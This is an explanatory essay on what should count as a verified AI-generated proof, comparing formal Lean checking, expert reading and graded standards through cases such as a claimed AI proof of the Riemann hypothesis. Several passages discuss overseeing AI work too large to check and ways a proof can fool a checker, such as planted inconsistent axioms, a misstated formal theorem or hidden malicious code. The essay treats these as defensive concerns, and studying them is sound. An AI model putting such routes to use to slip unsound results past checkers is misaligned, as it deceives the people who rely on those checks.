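# What Should Count as a Verified AI-Generated Proof

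## Proofs, proof checkers and the three candidate standards

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions mathematicians accept. For most of the subject's history, people wrote the proofs, and a theorem was settled once enough competent readers had found nothing wrong with its proof. AI systems now write proofs too, including some for problems that had been open for decades, and they write them faster than anyone can read them. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including one of 199 pages (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

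The growing volume of AI-assisted research does not depend on one company. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, used ordinary coding agents, which are language models that use tools and run in a loop. They gave the agents topics in optimization theory and physical science, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They have found no major error in the part they have checked, but they do not yet know whether the rest is correct. Much milder uses of AI also add to the volume. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, imagines a mathematician who writes every line of her proof herself but finishes in half the time because she uses a model to search the literature, test lemmas and speed up a program.

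Referees were already struggling before AI-generated proofs. Klowden and Tao note in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is prominent.

People currently use "verified" to mean quite different things when they talk about AI-written proofs. When OpenAI published solutions to ten older problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) called every step "fully verified" because the computer-checkable versions contained no unfinished parts. The research group Epoch AI tests AI systems on a list of unsolved problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), it records a solution when a checking program accepts it, but adds it to the headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton,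 2026) goes further. It argues that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read it, criticized it, taken it apart, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work, and that human attention limits how often that can happen.

### One small fact, proved twice

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that "proof" covers two kinds of object. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, with steps left for a trained reader to fill in. Here is one for the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even, following the classroom handout *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*:

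Let x and y be even integers. Then there are integers k and p with x = 2k and y = 2p. So x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p). Since k + p is an integer, x + y is even.

Even this leaves out steps, since the reader has to know that 2k + 2p equals 2(k + p) and that adding two integers gives an integer. The handout explains such steps because its readers are students. A research paper would skip them, along with larger ones that might take a specialist an afternoon to reconstruct.

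A formal proof is a proof written in a logical language in which every step follows from stated rules and a program can check it. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition that David Hilbert gave: a proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and the statement "A implies B", where B is the new line. Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written that way. It would be unbearably long. Software makes the idea workable by filling in most of the list itself, and the same fact about even numbers takes a few lines in a language called Lean. This version adapts one from the official tutorial for Lean:

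```lean
def IsEven (m : Nat) := ∃ k, m = 2 * k

theorem sum_is_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨p, hp⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨k + p, by rw [hk, hp, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number `m` (`Nat` is Lean's name for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) as even when there is some `k` with `m = 2 * k`. The next two lines state the theorem that, given a proof `hm` that `m` is even and a proof `hn` that `n` is even, `m + n` is even. The word `by` begins a list of commands. The first `obtain` line uses `hm` to get a number `k` and the fact `hk` that `m = 2 * k`. The second does the same for `n`, giving a number `p` and a fact `hp`. These are the same k and p as in the prose version.

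The last line gives `k + p` as the number whose double is `m + n`, then proves it. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces `m` with `2 * k` and `n` with `2 * p`, then uses `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law, to turn `2 * (k + p)` into `2 * k + 2 * p`. Both sides of the equation now match symbol for symbol, so Lean closes the proof. Without `Nat.mul_add`, Lean reports an error, although any human reader would accept the proof with that step left unstated.

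### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Most of a proof assistant exists for convenience. Lean's `rw` command, for instance, is a small program that works out tedious low-level steps for the author. Such programs can have bugs, so Lean passes the finished low-level proof to the kernel, the small part of the software that decides whether each step is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that keeping the kernel small leaves users with much less code to trust. A faulty `rw` would at worst build a proof that the kernel rejects. A fault in the kernel is more serious because it could be a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

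Lean's kernel can also accept a theorem whose proof is unfinished or relies on added assumptions. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step and return to it later, or declare new axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean's reference manual therefore tells users to print the list of axioms behind a theorem. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an entry called `sorryAx` means that the proof of the theorem, or of a result it depends on, is unfinished.

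Almost nobody proves theorems directly from the axioms. Lean users build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. For example, Mathlib includes the theorem `Nat.even_add`, which states that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd. With this theorem, the code above shrinks to a citation. The library saves labour, but it also fixes the meaning of terms, so "even" in a theorem that uses Mathlib's definition means whatever Mathlib defines it to mean.

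Until recently, the obstacle to formalizing proofs was the effort required. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that converting an informal proof into a formal one took five to ten times as long as writing the informal proof. AI systems have since taken over much of that work. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one model found the arguments for the ten problems of August 2026, helped people turn them into manuscripts, and then produced the Lean versions.

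AI-generated formal proofs are not always pleasant to read. *Lean Census* (2026) compared AI-generated Lean libraries with human-written ones and found that the AI proofs are longer, state more intermediate facts and put more of their text into pieces used only once. The purpose of the code may explain some of this, because members of the Mathlib community write one-off proofs with a similar structure. AI proofs are also not always longer. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's.

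### Four questions inside the word "verified"

Calling a proof verified can mean that somebody has answered any of four questions about it.

The kernel checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid, but an informal proof needs a reader with the right expertise to do this. In February 2026, OpenAI posted its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

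Statement fidelity is the property that a formal statement means the same thing as the intended theorem. If we change the 2 to a 1 in the Lean definition of `IsEven` above, every number counts as even and the theorem becomes worthless, yet the proof still goes through unchanged. The kernel can't detect the problem because it has no access to what the author meant by "even". The unaltered code also differs slightly from the prose version. The handout covers all integers, while the Lean theorem covers only natural numbers, so it doesn't apply to −4 + 6. Anyone can check fidelity in a one-line definition, but this gets harder when the statement rests on dozens of definitions, each resting on others. Lean's manual explicitly warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the right statement.

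Another question is whether anyone understands the argument. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to encounter more and more theorems whose proofs were produced without the reasoning people would need to discover or follow them. They write that readers usually want a proof to show which parts overcome the main difficulty, which are routine, and how the method might apply to other problems. A kernel check provides none of this. DeMillo and Lipton care most about whether people understand a proof, so more kernel checking would not satisfy them.

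The last question is whether the result is new and important. The theorem about even numbers passes the first three tests, but no journal would publish it. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, deliberately separates this question from the others. He would judge correctness by the same standard whether or not the author used AI, but when judging a paper as a human contribution, he would not count anything that standard AI tools could reproduce.

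Almost any combination of answers is possible. A formal proof of a badly worded statement has valid steps but doesn't prove the intended theorem. An informal argument with a gap may still teach its readers something new, and a correct proof of the right theorem may have had no human readers. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, doubts that existing journals can settle these questions for AI-generated work, and has built a site where mathematicians can publicly discuss, correct and eventually validate such results.

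### The three standards

Three rules for accepting a proof compete to settle the matter. Stated exactly, they are:

1. The formal standard. Accept a result when the kernel of a proof assistant has accepted a formal proof of it that has no unfinished steps and uses no axioms beyond the assistant's standard ones.
2. The human-checkable standard. Accept a result when experts in its field have read an informal proof of it and judged that proof correct without trusting its author.
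3. The graded standard. Give every proof a mark on a fixed scale, according to how much of it is correct and how serious its gaps are, and accept it for a given use when the mark reaches the level that use requires.

Under the formal standard, nobody has to read the proof. The standard also does not specify who vouches for the formal statement, so users have to add their own rule. Lean's manual gives one for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. A person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The tool does not check whether the person wrote the right statement.

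A human-checkable proof is an informal proof that experts in the field can read and judge correct without relying on the word of its author, whether a person or an AI system. The human-checkable standard also requires that experts have actually done this, because a readable proof may go unread. It doesn't specify how many experts must check the proof or how many hours they must spend.

The graded standard replaces a yes or no with a grade, such as a score from 0 to 7, as in mathematical olympiads, or a journal's verdict of "minor revisions". A gap here means a step that the proof asserts without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone could repair it. How people act on a grade can depend on what they need the proof for. Someone looking for ideas might use a proof with a serious gap, while someone designing a cipher would want a proof with the top mark.

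### False acceptance and false rejection

Any rule for deciding whether a proof counts as verified can make two kinds of error. It can accept an invalid proof (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection). A checker can easily avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every proof, or all false rejections by accepting every proof. So the claim that a method "never passes a wrong proof" means little unless we also know how many valid proofs it rejects.

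Whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse depends on what the check is for. In a discussion of tools for checking Lean proofs, Rute (2025) asked for one that might reject a few valid proofs it could not handle but would never accept an invalid one. That makes sense for a tool whose verdict other people will treat as final. Someone who oversees an AI system has reason to worry about both errors. Errors from false acceptances spread when later work builds on them. Leech and colleagues mention a 62-page AI proof about which equations have solutions in fractions; it relied on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. The harm from false rejections is less noticeable. An overseer who rejects every valid proof that is too hard to follow is left with only the results that people could have reached unaided, and so gets little out of the AI.

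The share of submitted proofs that are invalid matters as much as the quality of the checker. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker accepts 5% of invalid proofs and rejects 10% of valid ones. If 900 of 1,000 submitted proofs are valid, it accepts 810 valid proofs and 5 invalid ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 accepted proofs are invalid. If only 100 of the 1,000 are valid, it accepts 90 valid proofs and 45 invalid ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are invalid. An AI system that makes many attempts at hard problems can easily produce mostly invalid proofs.

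### Scalable oversight

In AI safety, scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. For example, a program can check the work, a second AI system can review it, or it can be split into pieces small enough for people to judge. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem in practice. They point out that academic publishing assumes an author has checked a paper before any referee sees it, and they had not yet checked all of their agents' output. They ask how people can stay in control of research they cannot keep up with, and do not claim to have the answer.

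Mathematics is the clearest place to study verification because it has an unusually firm standard of correctness. Klowden and Tao call it a suitable "sandbox" for questions about AI. Mathematicians agree almost universally on their axioms and rules of inference, so either side in a dispute can insist that the other spell out the argument until every step is a plain application of those rules. Klowden and Tao cite Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim.

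This is useful for testing oversight methods. Researchers can compare the verdicts of a weaker checker, such as a tired referee or a language model that grades proofs, with a formal proof of the same statement to learn how often the checker errs. Few other subjects offer a standard for this comparison. For example, the agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran also proposed laboratory experiments in another field, and the only way to judge those proposals is to run the experiments.

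## The case for accepting only machine-checked formal proofs

Supporters of the formal standard often start with how AI-written mathematics reads. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, edits a journal in a field where papers tend to be long, technical and hard to referee. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof*, she says that much of the mathematical text from the leading models is "pretty good and all of it looks good". "Pretty good" worries her because one minor error can lead a whole argument to the wrong conclusion.

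Readers treat how well a proof is written as evidence of whether it is correct. A referee who opens a manuscript full of misused terms can put it down after a page. If valid and invalid proofs read equally well, the referee has to check every line. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* illustrates this with an imagined letter from a stranger in Erode, India, containing a proof that might be brilliant or nonsensical. The recipient would need hours of careful study to find out which. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is valid without anyone having to judge the writer.

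In a small example from Riehl, a student asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices (square matrices whose transpose is their inverse) form a subspace, which would require their sums and multiples to be orthogonal too. Gemini defined both terms correctly but answered yes, supporting its answer with three false claims. The identity matrix and its negative, for instance, are both orthogonal, but their sum is the zero matrix, which is not. Models have improved enormously since then, which probably makes the problem worse for a referee because the remaining errors are in arguments that few people can follow.

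Riehl also doubts that referees check proofs line by line. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales turned to proof assistants. So did Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, who had doubts about one of his own proofs and noticed that every study group he knew of had stopped before reaching it.

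Riehl therefore proposes that artificially generated mathematical text should not count as a proof unless it comes as both an ordinary text and a formalization of every definition, theorem and proof. She would also require a proof assistant to accept the formalization and human experts to vet both versions. This is stricter than the formal standard, which requires no prose and no referee. She acknowledged in the same talk that even the milder idea of relying on computer-formalized proofs was "very much a minority point of view" among mathematicians.

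OpenAI's October 2026 release offers a little evidence for her side. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that have since been retracted over a sign error did not. But the retractions alone prove little, because if errors were equally likely with or without Lean code, three retracted papers would all lack it about one time in six (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17).

### Does AI text deserve a stricter rule?

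Kevin Buzzard (2025) posted the slide with Riehl's proposal in *Discussion*, an online thread for Lean users, and other mathematicians soon objected. Timothy Chow argued that a proof's origin should not matter once someone has vetted it properly. Mathematicians have published computer-assisted proofs for decades without first checking them in a proof assistant. Chow asked what would happen to the papers of Shalosh B. Ekhad, the name under which Doron Zeilberger credits his computer as a co-author.

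Riehl replied that she had deliberately set a higher standard for AI. Human authors know much more about a proof than they write down, so someone can often supply a missing step, and a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake. Terence Tao made the related point in the thread that authors try several strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failures. Some of that insight reaches the page, but a machine-generated proof can pass every test without it.

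This is a good reason to distrust a proof text on its own, but it may not apply to everything an AI system produces. Eric Vergo, an engineer who had left Apple to pursue mathematics, said that coding agents leave records of every failed attempt and change of plan. Tao agreed, and said he had sometimes found such records from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for mathematical constructions, more interesting than the final results. So part of what Riehl finds missing from AI proofs already exists, and developers could publish it.

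Chow had second thoughts within two days, for a tactical reason. Most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants, he wrote, but most also loathed proofs generated by language models, and that loathing might win support for proof assistants. He still saw two practical problems. One was that there is no clear line between human and AI work. He had sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof resting on a notebook for the commercial program Mathematica, and he had to email one of the authors to get a crucial component. The other was that a harsh rule for people who admit to using AI rewards those who hide it. Rute had already met a mathematician who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to say so.

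Requiring formal proofs from everybody would avoid both problems. In 2025 that would have meant what Chow called "months of hard labor" for most authors, but AI systems now do much of the formalization.

### The standard view of rigor

A philosophical account of rigor, known as the standard view, also supports requiring formal proofs. It holds that an informal proof is rigorous when someone could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, survey the view's defenders before arguing against it. Saunders Mac Lane described an informal proof as a sketch of a formal one and thought completing the sketch was routine. Yacin Hamami makes this routine completion part of his definition of rigor. Jeremy Avigad thinks formalizing a proof can take creative work, but holds that anyone who judges a proof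 correct is in effect judging that a formal version exists.

Jody Azzouni defends a looser version, in which an informal proof has to convince other mathematicians that a formal proof exists but doesn't have to encode any particular one. He thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

Avigad writes that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim". If so, accepting formal proofs never leads to accepting a false result, as long as the checker works and the formal statement matches the informal claim. On his view, enough work can also turn any correct informal proof into a formal one, so the formal standard has to turn away a valid result only until somebody formalizes it.

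Yehuda Rav, a critic of the formal standard, imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. He thought it would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. He also argued that formalization cuts the link between a proof and its subject, so that we only move symbols around and no longer talk about groups or manifolds. Supporters of the standard can accept nearly all of this, because Rav's oracle is never wrong and his complaint is about what people lose when they stop looking for answers themselves.

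Michael Detlefsen objected that mathematicians rarely formalize their proofs and don't write them in a way that makes formalization routine. This objection is stronger against Mac Lane and Hamami than against Avigad, who never said formalization was routine. Fenner Tanswell pointed out that one informal proof can have many formal versions, often in different systems, so it can hardly be shorthand for one of them. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, this may be a problem for Azzouni's version too. But when the formal standard is used as a rule for accepting results, any one formal proof is enough, regardless of which one the author had in mind.

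Kenny Easwaran's objection is more interesting for AI. He thinks a proof should let readers know the result for themselves, without taking the author's word for it. A formal proof partly achieves this. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check without trusting the author, but they have to trust the checker, and they learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have value. A correct proof can be about something nobody cares about, and some incorrect proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal. The formal standard would reject all of these incorrect proofs, which is a real drawback. But Weatherall and Wolfson also say that formal correctness tracks ordinary correctness so well because logicians designed formal systems to capture the methods mathematicians already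 used. This supports the formal standard, since most of what an overseer needs from a checker is a reliable test of whether a result holds.

### Buzzard's four questions

A Lean file can compile without meeting the formal standard. In the 2025 thread, Vergo described spending about 100 hours having Anthropic's Claude Code write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials. The code compiled, but Vergo, who called himself "barely a mathematician", could not tell whether it proved what he wanted.

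Kim Morrison, another participant, responded with a rule for AI-generated projects. One short file should state the main theorem using only Mathlib, and a second should contain only the proof, which may use any amount of other code. A reviewer can then read the first file and have the rest checked by machine.

A year later, Buzzard turned such advice into a procedure on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He said that people should ask four questions before calling a theorem correct because Lean has checked it:

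1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Only a person can judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean will spot the error at once.

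Large AI-generated proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Then his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not claim anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

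The third check catches code that compiles but proves something other than the intended theorem. The Lean tool Comparator does this by matching a proof against a trusted statement, and it also rejects proofs that use any axiom the user has not listed. Rute has warned that a proof can look convincing simply because inconsistent assumptions were placed just before the theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. He does not rule out extra axioms but thinks each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

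The remaining question is whether the proof itself is valid. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, so a cautious user also runs independently written checkers, often in other programming languages. A false proof would have to pass all of them. Buzzard stressed that nobody had yet systematically answered these questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, although he had no reason to expect failures.

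### The Riemann hypothesis

The most demanding test of the procedure came eight days after Buzzard's post. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could possibly be. Mathematicians have also published thousands of theorems that depend on it (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

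The argument builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogous result for curves over finite fields. That method relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude got around this problem by suggesting a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain has about √X links. In 2024, Weatherall and Wolfson wrote, while setting out Rav's argument, that automated theorem provers cannot have new ideas. Claude's suggestion makes that claim very hard to maintain.

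Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. The archive holds 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code, with no comments. He wrote that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. A few days later he admitted that the page count was a joke, which VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) reports angered mathematicians. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the draft at 60,000 pages. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading all the Lean code once, at the speed of ordinary English prose, would take more than 13 working years.

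The formal statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. With the variables renamed and the layout slightly changed, it reads:

```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line after the name takes any complex number `z` at which the zeta function is zero. The next condition excludes the "trivial" zeros, which are −2, −4, −6 and so on. (The `+ 1` makes the list start at −2, since `k` can be 0.) The condition `z ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no finite value. For every other zero, the real part `z.re` must be 1/2. A number theorist can check this in minutes, although it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. By contrast, Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the formal statement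 of the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem recently formalized by AI.

The other checks needed computers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded them as they finished on the day of the release. All the files compiled without errors. The main theorem, and four more that extend it to related functions, used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition there. Four checkers had accepted the proof by that evening:

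| Checker | What it is | Result on 20 November (times in UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | An independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | An independent checker with its own soundness proof | Accepted the exported proof at 21:19, after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
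| lean4lean | A kernel written in Lean itself | Accepted all 175,187 modules by about 21:55, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |

Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A strict tool can therefore fail to pass a valid proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result and answered each of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's exact statement. Several checkers had accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron, which both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set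 theory hold. The checkers read an exported data file and never ran Alpöge's code, so hidden malicious code could not have interfered with them.

The certification lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier reports that this run had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. The gap was small, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which comes from the company whose model found the proof. That could be a concern, but he published the files and commands so that others could repeat the work, and many people did.

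On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter, rewritten version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator and six kernels accepted it the next day, after five hours of checking.

The people who certified the proof had to read a short statement, trust Mathlib's definitions and run programs, but they did not have to understand the argument. Maier writes that nobody could explain it from end to end at that point, and Alpöge himself said he had not mastered large parts of it.

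A team led by Johan Commelin set a partial precedent when it formalized the proof Scholze had doubts about. Lean (2026) describes the team as having verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written the proof himself, so at least one person could say what each part was for.

The Riemann hypothesis proof meets the formal standard but not Riehl's, since Alpöge released no prose for referees to vet. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said a year earlier that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. Rubinstein has begun writing a prose account with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

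## The case for proofs that human experts can read and check

The computer checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof left mathematicians confident of a result that none of them could fully explain. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this falls short of what a proof is for. They want a proof to be something people can share and understand, and they think mathematicians prize proofs for giving "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem. For example, a student who hears in a lecture that there are infinitely many primes relies on the teacher's word until they work through Euclid's proof.

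Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A proof gives its readers reasons to believe a theorem that do not rest on anyone's testimony.
2. A proof that nobody can follow gives people only testimony, and the testimony comes from a machine.
3. So a proof that nobody can follow lacks what makes proof special.

Philosophers went over much of this ground decades ago, after a computer helped to prove the four-color theorem.

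### The four-color theorem

The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colors and took the smallest such map. They showed that it had to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, but that a map containing any of these could not be the smallest, a contradiction. Checking the arrangements took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

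*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes Appel as recalling that, in an early audience, people over 40 could not believe a computer's proof was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

Thomas Tymoczko turned the older group's worry into a philosophical argument in 1979. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, mathematicians had always expected a proof to be convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that a person can check it. The four-color proof was not surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. People trusted the result because they trusted the computer, based on what they knew about such machines. Tymoczko concluded that the calculation was a kind of experiment, and that the four-color theorem was the first theorem people knew through experience and not by reasoning alone.

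Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" to mean sometimes checking a proof step by step and sometimes taking it in as a whole. They adopt Bassler's names for these, local and global surveyability. A printout of every calculation would help with the first but hardly with the second, and Tymoczko thought mathematicians would have little use for one. Similarly, anyone who knows Lean can inspect any line of a very long Lean proof, but they might read every line without understanding why the theorem is true.

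Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still an ordinary proof even if a particular reader cannot follow it, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Swart (1980) also held that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people reach them, though he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Teller may well be right about what a proof is, but the testimony argument is about what readers have reason to believe. A reader who cannot follow a proof has to rely on something else, whoever wrote it.

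Someone who runs Lean's kernel on their own computer relies on an instrument, much as an astronomer relies on a telescope, so "testimony" is probably the wrong word for this kind of evidence. People can test an instrument on cases where they know the answer, and compare it with instruments that other people built. Tymoczko's comparison with an experiment fits better. Dag Prawitz agreed with him that people know such a theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

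So the second premise holds only in a weaker form, that an unreadable proof gives people the kind of evidence they get from an instrument. That evidence can be very strong. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker doubted that it differs in kind from the evidence people had before, because a long calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine carries it out. For example, a mathematician who fills forty pages with algebra relies on her eyesight and memory.

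Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes the theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, people come to know mathematics by trying to refute claims. For example, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points becomes convinced that two is the maximum. A person who sees only Lean's certificate misses this experience, because Lean has checked each step for them. That is a loss for anyone trying to learn the subject. But the complaint about trust applies equally to a mathematician who believes a theorem because a good journal printed it.

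### Results that mathematicians take on trust

Mathematicians routinely rely on proofs they haven't read, which is the main difficulty for the first premise. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston recalls how he learned as a graduate student what counted as a proof. Each field had theorems that everybody cited without proving. Newcomers picked up some idea of why these theorems were true and then cited them too, without necessarily reading the papers in their own bibliographies. Even when Thurston did read a paper in his own area, he looked for the ideas between the lines, and often felt it would be easier to write out the details himself than to decipher the author's.

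De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians have to trust each other in practice, but they think it matters that one person can, in principle, check a proof alone. If "in principle" means with unlimited time, 17 million lines of Lean qualify, because every step follows from stated rules. If it means that a working mathematician could do it in a few free months, many human proofs fail, including Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which twelve referees could not fully check.

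An intermediate reading of the human-checkable standard supports their case better. It requires that somebody understand the proof but lets everyone else rely on testimony, which is weaker than the first premise but closer to how mathematics works. When a mathematician cites a theorem she has not checked, she relies on other people, some of whom have followed the argument and can answer questions about it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the chain of trust currently ends at a set of programs.

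Thurston thought the controversy over the four-color theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He believed it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared these people with beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the list.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned against generalizing from Thurston. They wrote that he might understand things well enough through informal channels, but he was a mathematician of extraordinary power, and others had different needs. The history of the four-color theorem gives some support to both sides. Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof* that Alfred Kempe published a readable proof in 1879 and that about ten years passed before anyone realized it was wrong, so there was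 good reason to care about correctness.

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that making the proof of the four-colour theorem more intelligible and convincing would require more use of computers, not less. He wanted a single run of a program, along with a proof that a positive result could be trusted. Gonthier's formal proof of 2008 went a long way towards this. It dealt with the doubts about correctness, but it still relied on a large number of cases, so it did little for anyone who, like Thurston, wanted an explanation.

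### Correct proofs that teach little

Mathematicians judge a proof partly by what Klowden and Tao call its "smell", an impression formed before they check the steps. A good smell comes partly from the sense that the argument explains something. This impression is also useful in checking. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but someone can probably repair the proof if its strategy is clear and resembles earlier successful ones.

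An AI system trained only to produce formally correct arguments could write what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs. These might look well written and pass every formal test, yet teach readers much less than they expected about the surrounding mathematics. In an early example, Google's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean accepted but that contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

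An odorless proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem holds, but anyone who wants to reuse its method has to extract the idea first. Trombetti calls this "humanization" and thinks a mathematician who turns fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument deserves credit for it.

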